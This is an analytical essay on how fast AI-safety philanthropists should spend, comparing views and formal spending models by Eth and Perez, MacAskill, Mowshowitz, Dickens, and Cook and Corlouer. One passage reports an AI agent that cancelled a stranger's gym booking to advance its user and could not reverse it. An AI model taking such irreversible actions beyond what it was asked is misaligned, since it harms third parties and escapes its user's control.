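For donors who sell lab shares but want to stay invested in AI, Eth and Perez suggest Nvidia and Google, whose shares can be sold at any time. One commenter calculated that an investment in Nvidia shares, half funded by borrowing, had returned about 120% a year since January 2021. The commenter admitted cherry-picking the example, and borrowing would have multiplied losses as well as gains.

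Ease of selling was a stronger argument when Anthropic was private and its employees had to wait for occasional share sales. Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025) describes a way around the wait, in which an outside donor would immediately give cash to a charity and take over the financial interest in an employee's shares. Anthropic wasn't much interested. The company is now public, and employees can sell their stock whenever they like once their lockups end.

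Another reader thought holders of Anthropic shares should sell before one AI company pulled far ahead of the others, which might happen suddenly. If Anthropic took the lead, donations might matter less to someone who trusts it to act responsibly. If a less careful company did, Anthropic's shares could lose value just when their owners most wanted money for regulation.

### What readers disputed

The most discussed objection was that donors will know more in a year. The commenter who raised it had recently put money into a donor-advised fund and already regretted it, because they now preferred recipients that such a fund can't support. They still thought the arguments for giving soon were stronger overall.

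Another reader illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a donor values $1 for her favourite project today as much as $1.70 for the same project next year. She might find a better project by then, so she values $1.40 that she can spend freely next year as much as $1.70 tied to the original project. This lowers the return she needs to justify waiting from 70% to 40%. Ordinary investments earn far less than 40%, though shares in AI labs have earned more.

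Eth replied that donors will be wiser next year mainly because people will have spent money and learned from the results, so giving more now helps both the giver and other donors learn. This is a good argument for donors as a group, who learn little if they all wait, but it is weaker for one person with $100,000, who can wait and learn from everyone else's grants.

Several readers doubted that money was the main constraint. One thought that existing funders such as Coefficient Giving could already have spent ten times as much if they had been less cautious and better at expanding their grantmaking. If so, more wealth might not increase giving much within a year or two, and a donor who waited would face less competition than Eth and Perez predict. Another said they had expected many new donors after a prominent public statement on AI risk, but few had appeared.

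One reader argued that the case depends on what AI safety includes. As concern about catastrophe spreads, governments and ordinary philanthropists may well start funding work to prevent it. They are less likely to fund research on whether AI systems can suffer, for example. A donor who cares mainly about such questions has less reason to fear that others will fund the best work before she does.

Early donors also help decide which organisations grow and whose views policymakers hear. One commenter considered this an underrated reason to give soon. But another thought that people with a lot of equity in AI labs were probably too keen on harmful AI projects, and half hoped they would wait to give.

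### How much to keep back

Eth and Perez say donors as a group should spread their giving over time and not neglect later years, and they don't tell every donor to spend everything. A donor who thinks the group should keep a lot of lab equity may still have reason to sell her own if other donors are holding too much. The case for following Eth and Perez's advice therefore weakens as more people follow it. If most of Anthropic's staff sold and donated when their lockups ended, the next donor would have a better reason to save.

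Manifund thinks large donors should give away 30–50% of their charitable budgets before the end of 2029, which would still leave at least half for later. It was replying to MacAskill, who favours keeping most of the money for the intelligence explosion and estimated that such a donor might give away 5% by then.

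## The case for investing now and giving during the intelligence explosion

MacAskill explained his view to Tom Davidson in a July 2026 Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* Both are senior research fellows at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress. Like Eth and Perez, MacAskill thinks powerful AI may come soon. But he argues that large donors should invest most of their money until the intelligence explosion begins, then spend it during the explosion.

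In 2019 William MacAskill doubted that this century was unusually influential. By 2025 he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, as he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded. Forethought describes the conversation about giving as early-stage research. It also showed a draft to Manifund and a few others, but in late November 2026 the list of articles on his Forethought page still had no paper on when to give.

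### Multiplying the money first

MacAskill thinks a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect extraordinary investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times her money. That is 58% to 151% a year over five years, or 26% to 58% a year over ten.

Full automation is one reason to expect high returns. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them, so each extra machine earns less. If machines could do all the work, the return on capital would fall much less as companies added machines. Trammell discussed this effect on Forethought's podcast, *ForeCast* (2026).

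Returns this high also require most investors to be wrong. If they all expected AI shares to rise tenfold, they would buy until the price reflected it, and later buyers would earn an ordinary return. MacAskill and Davidson think the market hasn't priced this in. A hundredfold rise from the flotation price would value Anthropic at about $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. That could happen only if AI made the economy much larger. A tenfold rise would require less economic growth, but would still value Anthropic at $15 trillion.

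Readers of Manifund's reply disagreed about whether a donor can count on such gains. One said that anyone who could reliably find them should start a competitor to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Another answered that no special skill was needed, because Anthropic and Nvidia were obvious choices for people who expected powerful AI, and those two alone could far outperform the stock market. The first reader already owned as many such shares as they could get, but objected to treating the shares' future returns as known.

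### Why AGI need not be a deadline

MacAskill would spend most of the money after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Some donors instead treat the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, as their deadline for giving everything away.

He explains in earlier research why he thinks so much would still be at stake. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would have to make many important decisions quickly. Some of these, such as what rights to give digital beings and who gets newly valuable resources in space, would be hard to reverse. A donor who had already spent everything could influence those decisions only through work she had paid for earlier.

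She would also need enough time to make grants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts very rapid progress, perhaps a century's worth in a decade, even if AI doesn't improve its own software and the computing power behind it stops growing. A decade would be long enough for many rounds of grants. The intelligence explosion itself could be much shorter. According to a 2026 article in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, it is somewhat likely that three years of AI progress will happen in one, but much less likely that ten will.

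*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also supports acting earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems, and they suggest things to do today. They also warn that there won't be time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. If so, the intelligence explosion would be a bad time for a donor to make her first large grants.

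### AI workers in place of charity staff

Charities often find it harder to hire good people than to raise money. Suppose a research group with 20 staff receives enough money to employ 200. It must find 180 people with the right skills, many of whom already do similar work elsewhere, then train and manage them. If it tries to do this in a year, its work will probably get worse. MacAskill argues that AI systems able to replace human workers would remove this limit. In this example, the group could start using 180 AI workers on the day the grant arrived.

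Difficulty hiring is one reason an extra dollar does less good as spending rises. If a large donor expects AI workers to lower n, the measure of diminishing returns in the earlier formula, from 2 to 0.5, she has a strong reason to keep most of her money until they are available.

She may not need to wait for full replacement. If AI could do 90% of every job in the group, its 20 people could do the work of 200. AI already provides some of this help. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #181*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter, that the researcher John Wentworth had found in the previous few months that Claude was finally speeding up his theoretical work on AI agents meaningfully. As AI takes over more of the work, the best time to spend may last several years.

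Charities would also need AI workers they could trust. Mowshowitz described a man in Australia who asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, so it cancelled the first person's and moved the man up. He asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. An agent that treated a charity's rivals or research subjects the same way could do much more damage.

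### What the money could buy

When AI makes intellectual work cheap, anything AI can't easily produce becomes expensive by comparison. MacAskill expects some institutions to adjust too slowly, leaving "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who move faster. For example, if a century of progress takes a decade, a foundation that needs six months to approve a grant will miss as much progress in that time as now happens in five years.

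He and Davidson also think the patent system would stop making sense. Patents typically last 20 years, so if progress were ten times faster than today, a patent could keep an invention expensive through the equivalent of two centuries of progress at today's pace. A donor might pay AI researchers to invent a treatment and let anyone make it. They also discussed how to avoid a future where only a small elite can get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A donor could pay for wider access if the companies that owned the AI systems were willing to sell it.

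Their most ambitious proposal, which they call differential intellectual development, is to direct AI researchers to fields that would make rapid change safer or wiser. They suggest biodefence, information security and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. They also suggest neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people, and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

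Donors may be able to buy better results by paying for more computing power. In Forethought's newsletter, James Tillman explained that some AI models now keep improving on a task even when they use far more computing power than they used on any one task in training. He thinks this probably works best where progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics and computer security.

Of the proposed fields, information security therefore looks most promising. In biodefence, AI could design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to make it and test whether it worked. Moral philosophy is harder still because nobody has a reliable way to grade the answers. Mowshowitz had a similar doubt about a new index of how well AI reasons about conceptual questions, which the AI safety group Redwood built with Anthropic. The index relies on human judgments, so he didn't expect it to be accurate for systems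 that reason better than people do. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for security research but much less reason to pay for population ethics. So a donor's money would make the most difference in fields like population ethics, where she would find it hardest to judge the work.

### What to do in the meantime

MacAskill divides donors' options before the intelligence explosion into ordinary gifts, investments, and spending that will help them give more, faster and better during it. Manifund quotes him as saying that this preparatory spending "will often actually look the best". For example, a donor might pay a small team to test AI systems as grant reviewers, or arrange access to computing power in advance.

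Some preparations also need to start early because they involve slow physical work. In a comment on Manifund's post, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, suggested growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to AGI, so this work should be done well before then.

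A donor who waits might also change her mind about what the money is for. MacAskill and Davidson discussed preventing this value drift by irrevocably giving the money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. She would choose their purposes and rules now, and couldn't take the money back if she later became less generous or wanted more power. Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges, so those pledges offer no such protection. But the donor would have to write the rules before knowing which opportunities will matter, and a constitution strict enough to keep trustees to her purpose could also stop them from taking one of the bargains she had waited for.

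An ordinary American private foundation would also have to spend faster than MacAskill suggests. The law requires it to give away 5% of its assets a year, which would use up about 14% of the fund in three years if its investments didn't grow. His draft suggested spending roughly 5% by the end of 2029. If the foundation's investments rose sharply, the required payouts would be an even larger share of its original budget.

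MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This fits with his guess that today's good opportunities amount to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Someone with $100,000 would not use up the best of them, though someone with $10 billion quickly could. Small donors also gain less from setting up their own foundation or AI research programme, because the setup costs would use up much of their money.

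Trammell, by contrast, assumed that larger funders would spend too quickly, so in his model small patient donors had the most to gain from waiting. If large donors followed MacAskill's advice, more good projects would go unfunded in the next few years, and a small donor would have a stronger reason to give now.

### Five percent or half

Manifund wants large donors to give 30–50% by the end of 2029. In its August reply, it didn't say whether MacAskill's 5% included preparatory spending. It also thought his distinction between ordinary gifts and preparation was less sharp than it seemed, since ordinary grants also prepare charities and donors for later. The two figures may therefore differ partly because each side counts different spending.

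A single percentage can't suit every large donor. Suppose good current opportunities total $300 million a year, or $900 million over three years. A donor with $18 billion could fund all of them with 5% of her money. A donor with $1 billion could give half and still leave $400 million for others to fund. If Anthropic's founders honoured their $112 billion in pledges, 5% would be $5.6 billion, about six times the $900 million. Manifund's range would be roughly $34–56 billion.

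Manifund thinks the opportunities are larger than MacAskill does. It expected $20 billion to go into the 2026 American elections and probably much more into the 2028 elections, and thought it extremely valuable to have wise leaders in office during the intelligence explosion. The timing strongly supports this example, because the president elected in 2028 will serve until January 2033 and nobody can fund that campaign later. But the midterms gave little sign that AI safety donors could reliably turn large sums into victories. Manifund also joked that a donor could buy Hampshire College in Massachusetts. That would be an easy way to spend a few hundred million dollars, but MacAskill was estimating how much a donor could spend well.

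Manifund also expects charitable giving to grow faster than any one donor's AI investments, because many future donors own AI shares too. When Manifund warned about letting AI take over, it was responding to MacAskill's suggestion that donors might "offload" running a foundation to "some aligned AI", meaning one that reliably does what people intend.

This would be circular if the foundation's main purpose were to learn how to build such a system, because the donor would need to solve the problem before she could safely hand over the money meant to solve it. The objection is weaker if people still choose the projects and check the results, especially in fields such as biodefence. But close human supervision would slow the work, and she would lose some of the speed that made waiting attractive.

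Manifund and Forethought both benefit from early donations. Manifund seeks money for its own grantmaking programme and hosts a fundraising page for Forethought, *Research on how to navigate the transition*. Forethought also asked for donations in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), where it said that Coefficient Giving and the philanthropic adviser Longview were recommending it to donors. MacAskill's advice to wait therefore goes somewhat against the interest of Forethought, his employer, though his exception for preparatory spending could easily cover Forethought's research.

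### Learning that AI may not speed up

MacAskill has a worry similar to Manifund's. He said his argument might fail if donors can learn to give well on a large scale only through a series of real-world attempts, each depending on the results of the last. AI could analyse those results quickly, but it couldn't make them arrive sooner. Suppose each round of grants takes a year, with nine months of waiting for results and three months of analysis. Even if AI made the analysis instant, five rounds would take three years and nine months.

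Manifund cited MacKenzie Scott as a donor who moved quickly from small gifts to huge ones. She began giving away billions of dollars soon after her divorce from Amazon's founder. Manifund gave no evidence about how well her grants had worked, so her example shows that a donor can give away large sums quickly, but not whether she could have done more good with practice.

Whether a donor should give 5% or 30–50% could depend on how much practice she needs. Suppose she can at most double her giving each year without making serious mistakes. The table shows two possible plans as shares of her starting fund, ignoring investment growth.

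| Year | Starting with 1% | Starting with 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 6% |
| 2028 | 2% | 12% |
| 2029 | 4% | 24% |
| Total by the end of 2029 | 7% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 16% | the last 10% |
| Total by the end of 2031 | 31% | 100% |

The first plan gives away slightly more than MacAskill's figure by the end of 2029, and the second falls within Manifund's range. If the intelligence explosion comes in 2030 and lasts two years, the donor on the first plan will still have 69% of her starting fund when it ends. Investment growth makes this worse, since after a tenfold gain she would have far more money to spend without any added practice at spending it.

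But if she can learn from small grants and then expand suddenly, starting slowly does little harm. She could test several approaches with 1% of her money and use AI workers to repeat the best ones at a much larger scale. MacAskill's argument depends on something like this being possible. It seems more plausible for research that AI can do and check by itself than for political work, which depends on people who have to get to know and trust her.

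### Survival and the quality of the future

Mowshowitz rejected MacAskill's advice much more bluntly, in a passage that Denkenberger quoted under Manifund's post. He called it "so bonkers" that he couldn't understand how MacAskill had reached it. He thought anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their charitable money as quickly as possible to help it go well. By the time their investments paid off, they might be dead, or humanity might have permanently lost. If things were going well, money would be plentiful and the best chances to influence events would have passed.

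He accepted some hedging between possible futures and didn't object to people investing for their own use. But he thought investing in AI to give later was especially bad because it could speed up the danger. Buying existing shares doesn't give an AI company cash directly, though a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. One small donor's effect on that price would be tiny.

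Mowshowitz leaves out the period MacAskill cares about most, when AI workers are cheap, people are still in charge and the outcome is undecided. If this period lasts several years, the money could still do a great deal. But if it lasts a few weeks, or people lose control before anyone recognises it has begun, Mowshowitz is probably right even if investment returns are enormous.

An argument this strong for giving now may also support borrowing to give more. In an earlier paper, *When should an effective altruist donate*, MacAskill asked why donors with strong reasons to give immediately shouldn't borrow to do so, at least when interest rates are low. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz but won't borrow needs to explain why. She might reasonably say that powerful AI could arrive later than she expects and leave her with debts she can't repay.

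Denkenberger noted that MacAskill hardly talked about risk in the conversation. Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply, thought this reflected a deeper disagreement. She said MacAskill believes that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so that aiming for the best of them matters far more than preventing catastrophe. Forethought's page for him lists essays including *No Easy Eutopia*, with Fin Moorhouse, and *Beyond Existential Risk*, with Guive Assadi. It lists no reply to Manifund or Mowshowitz.

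Whether a donor would do more good by preventing extinction or by improving the futures in which humanity survives depends on how likely survival is and how good those futures would be. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average surviving future is a tenth as good as the best possible one, removing the whole risk of extinction would add 2% of the best possible value (20% × 10%). Doubling the average value of surviving futures would add 8% (80% × 10%). But if humanity has a 50% chance of surviving and the average surviving future is 90% as good as the best, removing the risk would add 45%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add only 5%.

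These calculations leave out how much each improvement would cost and whether a donor could make it. They also don't show that she should wait, because someone who wants to improve surviving futures might need to act now if companies and governments are already making choices that will be hard to undo. Carol N suggested that it might become clearer how to influence the long-term future once the intelligence explosion is under way, and MacAskill's case depends on this being true.

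Waiting can still be the better choice when the chance of catastrophe is high. If a donor's money has a 50% chance of becoming useless but otherwise grows tenfold, waiting does more good on average as long as a later dollar does more than a fifth as much good as one given today. But if early donations could substantially reduce that 50% chance, the best donations today would do far more good per dollar than the average one, and she should fund those first.

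## How much the arrival date of powerful AI should change the spending rate

Eth and Perez, MacAskill and Mowshowitz all think powerful AI may come soon, yet they give donors very different advice. To decide how fast to spend, a donor needs both a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive and a view about what her money could do afterwards.

### Arrival as a yearly risk

If giving stops mattering when transformative AI arrives, a funder can treat its arrival like any other way of losing her fund and add its yearly probability to her discount rate. If she puts that probability at 20%, her discount rate d rises from 1% to 21%. With returns r still at 7%, the earlier formula for the best spending rate, (d + (n − 1)r)/n, then gives much higher rates.

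| n | Best rate without the AI risk | Best rate with it | Yearly change in spending with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | spend nothing yet | 35% | −28% |
| 1 | 1% | 21% | −14% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% | −7% |

The AI risk reverses the effect of steeply diminishing returns on how fast the funder should spend. Without the risk, she wants her spending to grow over time, and steeply diminishing returns are a reason to spend some of the money sooner, whereas with the risk she wants to spend early, and they are a reason to hold some back. If her discount rate equals her 7% investment return, she should spend exactly 7% a year, whatever n is.

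If powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, it will probably arrive within four years. At 5% a year, it has an even chance of arriving within about 14 years, and the best spending rate is between 5% and 6.5% for all three values of n. A funder with moderate timelines therefore doesn't need to know much about diminishing returns to choose a rate.

In real forecasts, the chance of AI arriving varies from year to year. If n = 1, a donor can use any forecast by dividing her fund between years in proportion to how much each year counts. A year with a 50% chance of coming before AI counts half as much as this year, before any other discounting. At a discount rate of 21%, all the years together count about 4.8 times as much as this year alone, so she spends 1/4.8 of the fund, or 21%, this year.

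The same risk affects which charities a donor should choose, as Tristan Cook argued in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*. Suppose a school programme raises its pupils' incomes by the same amount every year for 40 years. If each year brings a 20% chance that AI makes the gain irrelevant, the expected benefit falls from 40 years of higher income to about five. Immediate pain relief would keep its full value. A donor to global health might therefore respond to short timelines by changing charities as well as giving sooner.

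### If AI makes money more useful

The calculation changes completely if money still matters after AI arrives. Let B be the number of ordinary years that later giving is worth. If B is 5, doubling the money left on arrival does as much good as doubling her spending in five ordinary years. Let h be the yearly chance of arrival, and let d go back to 1%, for all other risks. If n = 1, the best spending rate is

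s = (d + h)/(1 + hB).

This comes from dividing the fund among periods in proportion to how much each counts. The years before arrival count as 1/(d + h) years in total. The period after arrival counts as B years multiplied by h/(d + h), a factor that accounts for the wait and the chance of losing the fund first. This year gets one year's share of the total.

| Value of giving after arrival (B) | Best rate if h is 5% | Best rate if h is 20% |
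|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 6% | 21% |
| 5 years | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| 20 years | 3% | 4.2% |
| 100 years | 1% | 1% |
| 200 years | 0.55% | 0.51% |

For a funder with a 1% discount rate, the arrival date makes no difference at B = 100, because she already counts all future giving as worth 100 years. If B is above 100, an earlier arrival is a reason to spend slightly less now.

Mowshowitz's position is close to the top row. At a 20% yearly chance, MacAskill's suggestion of spending roughly 5% by the end of 2029 would be right if B were between 50 and 60. The lower end of Manifund's range, 30% by the same date, would be right if B were about 4. Neither side has put its case this way, but the gap shows how much they disagree about the value of money after AI arrives, even if they agree about when it will arrive.

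B is an average over good and bad outcomes. If AI is as likely to make money useless as to make it worth 40 years of giving, B is 20. This formula leaves out the possibility that a funder's early grants change those odds.

### Dickens's model of a research deadline

In 2021, Dickens built a model in which early spending does affect the outcome. A group of donors starts with a fixed sum and decides once per decade how much to spend on AI safety research and how much to invest. They need to complete a certain amount of research before AGI arrives, but they know neither the amount nor the date. If they finish in time, humanity survives and they can spend whatever money is left. Otherwise everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

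For both unknowns, Dickens used a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values. The longer the donors go without seeing AGI, the more additional time they expect it to take, so they spend less once the median date has passed.

If the median arrival date is 2050, roughly what expert surveys suggested at the time, the best plan is to spend about 3% of the fund a year around that date. If the median is a century away, the donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards.

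Even the shortest timeline therefore gave only 5%, partly because Dickens valued leftover money at its logarithm. In an earlier version, where donors cared only about survival, they spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes everything. Dickens thought that result was too easy, since donors with nothing else to buy will naturally spend a lot on safety. One commenter preferred the earlier version, arguing that a good outcome from AGI would be so valuable that donors shouldn't accept any extra risk of extinction to have more money left.

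The logarithm also makes the 3% figure depend partly on the unit used to count money, and no unit is obviously right. If $1 billion is left, its natural logarithm is 20.7 in dollars but 6.9 in millions of dollars. Doubling the money adds 0.7 either way. So if extinction counts as zero, extra money matters three times as much relative to survival when the donors count in millions.

Dickens called this a toy model and pointed out that money can't instantly buy as much research as a funder wants. He trusted its conclusion that shorter timelines call for faster spending more than he trusted its specific numbers. When a commenter asked about people instead of money, he tried a version in which recruitment and training earned 20% a year. With a return that high and a median arrival date of 2050, the best plan was to spend all the time until 2050 building up the workforce.

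### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model, with support from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where Cook worked. One funder controls all the money meant for AI safety and tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. She has three stocks:

- Money (M) earns a return until she spends it.
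- Research (R) includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models that she can use.
- Influence (I) is her say over how others develop AGI, whether through personal connections or through laws.

With Cook's preferred inputs, the stocks change each year at these rates:

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x is yearly spending on research, y is yearly spending on influence, and c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Doubling the research budget speeds up new research by only 23%, and doubling the influence budget speeds up new influence by 15%. Influence fades by 25% a year, compared with 3% for research, because the companies she has influenced may fall behind others. Competition also raises the price of influence. Cook guessed that c had fallen to 0.6 by 2022 and would eventually reach 0.02.

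Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. At the bottom of the curve, extra work barely helps. In the middle it helps a great deal, and near the top there is little left to gain. If Q(t) is the chance of success when AGI arrives in year t, and p(t) is the probability that it arrives then, the funder maximises

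U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt,

with d at 2% a year for other catastrophes and for anything else that would make her work useless.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by close to 8.5% a year after a decade. Cook and Corlouer varied the median date of AGI and the difficulty of making it go well. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030.

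| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The S-shaped curve explains why the hard case has both the highest and the lowest rates. If AGI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance of leaving the flat bottom of the curve. If it is far away, she can save until she has enough money to reach the steep part. For the same reason, a funder who started with ten times as much money would spend at a much higher rate.

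Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should collectively spend at least 5% of their money each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the actual rate in 2022 was at most 3%. The best plan usually improved the chance of success by 5–15% compared with spending only the investment return. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would raise a 30% chance of success to 33%. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the gain ranged from under 2% in the hard case with a median arrival date of 2050 to 39% in the medium case with a median of 2030.

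The highest rates come from fixing every input at a single value. In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random, to find a spending plan that does well across many possible worlds. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change her rate once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% after. Cook warned that the simulation used few samples. Still, a funder who doesn't know how hard the problem is should give these figures more weight than the 35%.

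### Last-minute spending

The closest thing to MacAskill's plan in Cook and Corlouer's model is a "fire alarm", when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can quickly spend some of her remaining money. Their main results assume there is no alarm. Adding one that let her spend 10% of her money over six months raised her score by 36%, and one that let her spend 20% over a year raised it by 56%. Surprisingly, the alarm also increased how much she should spend beforehand.

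Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model, which makes the value of spending after the alarm depend on the unit of money. Cook expected late research spending to be less productive, so he lowered its exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. If the funder spends $100 million and counts in millions, this change cuts the research she gets in a year from 4.0 units to 1.3. If she counts in billions, the same change raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. Cook answered that the mistake didn't affect the main results, because they had no alarm, and that the lower exponent at least reduced productivity as intended when money was counted in millions. He planned to use the same exponent throughout and multiply the result by a constant. Cook later commented that he hadn't computed the results with a corrected alarm, so the 36% and 56% aren't reliable.

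Cook and Corlouer's second model is about building up capacity and then using it in a "crunch". The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust. She can use some of it for work that helps immediately but loses about 40% of its value each year, such as asking AI developers for favours. If the median arrival year is 2030, she should use 5–10% of the stock each year, but only up to about 3% if the median is 2040 or 2050. In every case the crunch peaks after the most likely arrival year, because the stock is still growing quickly then.

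Trammell welcomed the general approach but thought the mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. He also questioned the assumption of a single funder, because his own model treats timing as a game between several funders. Cook replied that AI safety donors share a goal closely enough for the simplification to work. That claim was more plausible in 2022 than it is now that thousands of Anthropic employees are about to become donors.

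Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its assumption that nobody outside the funder's control does useful research. If governments and AI companies do a lot of it, the timing of the funder's spending matters much less. The model also leaves out the possibility that her spending could delay AGI, which some of the policy work she funds might be meant to do.

### The value of a better forecast

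*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. It compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to one from the prediction site Metaculus with a median of 2039. A funder gains about 40% if she goes from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one and changes her spending to match. She gains about 20% from the opposite correction. The difference makes sense because a funder who saves for too long may never get to use the money, while one who spends too early still has the research she paid for.

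But the funder gains this much only by changing their mind almost completely. When Cook changed the funder's confidence by less than ten percentage points, the funder gained almost nothing. Funders were also spending so slowly in 2022 that they should have sped up under either forecast.

Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, reached a similar conclusion without a model. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argued that a plan is too fragile if every new forecast changes it. Under her post, the commenter tlevin called the timing of philanthropy an exception, because the reasons to spend later become much weaker if the key decisions are only a few years away. Both can be right, because a donor needs to know whether AI is more likely in five years or in 25 but can ignore most monthly updates.

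### Whether to plan mainly for an early arrival

A donor may also want to give some arrival dates more weight than their probability warrants, because her money would do more good in those futures. Forethought calls this leverage. People often argue that short timelines have the most leverage because the danger is greater and fewer people are working on it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this, at least for funders.

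Forethought compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one would be better, so two researchers each estimated how good that future would be for each date. Both rated it highest for 2035, which one put at 29% better than 2027 and the other at 54% better. An earlier date makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a later one gives authoritarian governments more influence. A donor should therefore concentrate on the 2027 case only if she could reduce takeover risk by at least 30–50% more in it than in the 2035 case.

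Forethought believed that experienced researchers who can start immediately might manage this. Funders probably can't, because new organisations need time to grow before they can use tens of billions of dollars. Forethought therefore advised funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035, and people who want to improve the future in other ways to focus on later ones. It admitted that it might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The difference between researchers and funders doesn't depend on that ranking, but it applies mainly to very large sums, since a donor with $100,000 can pay a researcher who is ready to start now.

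tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, took the opposite view, starting from when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post then multiplied the years before 2029 by three, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to see what to do, and divided the years after 2036 by three. This raised the share before 2029 from 15% to 44%.

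Under the rule for n = 1, a donor who accepted these weights would set aside 44% of her fund for the period before 2029, instead of 15%. The multipliers therefore matter more than most disagreements about dates, but they came from a survey on a slightly different question, and tlevin said they could easily be totally wrong.

### What forecasts made in 2026 imply

Forecasts still vary widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated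 in less than five years.

Because Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts have long tails, a donor should keep some money in case AI is still decades away. This lowers her spending rate considerably. If n = 1, money stops mattering when AI arrives, and other risks add 1% a year, Ord's forecast implies spending about 4–5% of the fund this year and Kokotajlo's roughly 10%, compared with about 7% and 18% under a constant yearly risk with the same medians. She should also review her rate as the years pass.

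Ord drew a related lesson about slow projects. If there is a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, a project that pays off in five years keeps about 80% of its value. For someone who shares the commenter's forecast, it keeps only half. Even then, a slow project is the better choice if it would otherwise do three times as much good as a quick one.

Several forecasters have since moved their dates closer. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had become slightly shorter again. This direction is consistent with *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared forecasts with the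 previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little.

The dates in the older models need adjusting for the time that has passed. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, a 2030 median was eight years away, and eight years from now is late 2034. Kokotajlo's 2030 is now fewer years away than any median they tested, and Ord's 2038 falls between their short and medium cases.

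Their funder's wealth is just as out of date. They based her $4 billion on an estimate that effective altruist donors had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His company, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after they published. AI has since created new fortunes. If a tenth of the $248 billion in Anthropic's three charitable channels went to AI safety, it would be about six times their starting sum. In the model, the funder should spend faster if powerful AI is closer, and also if the fund is larger.

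Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either model with current AI timelines and funding levels. In 2022, Cook hoped to write an update assuming shorter timelines and less money. He later guessed that money probably won't be useful after AGI, and that donors should therefore give more aggressively.

All these rates apply to the field as a whole, so a small donor shouldn't copy the ideal percentage. So far, the new AI fortunes are reaching charities more slowly than even Ord's forecast would justify. If money loses its value when AI arrives, that slow pace is a reason for a small donor to give everything now. But if little of the new wealth ever goes to AI safety, she should ignore that wealth and look only at how fast the field's existing donors are spending.

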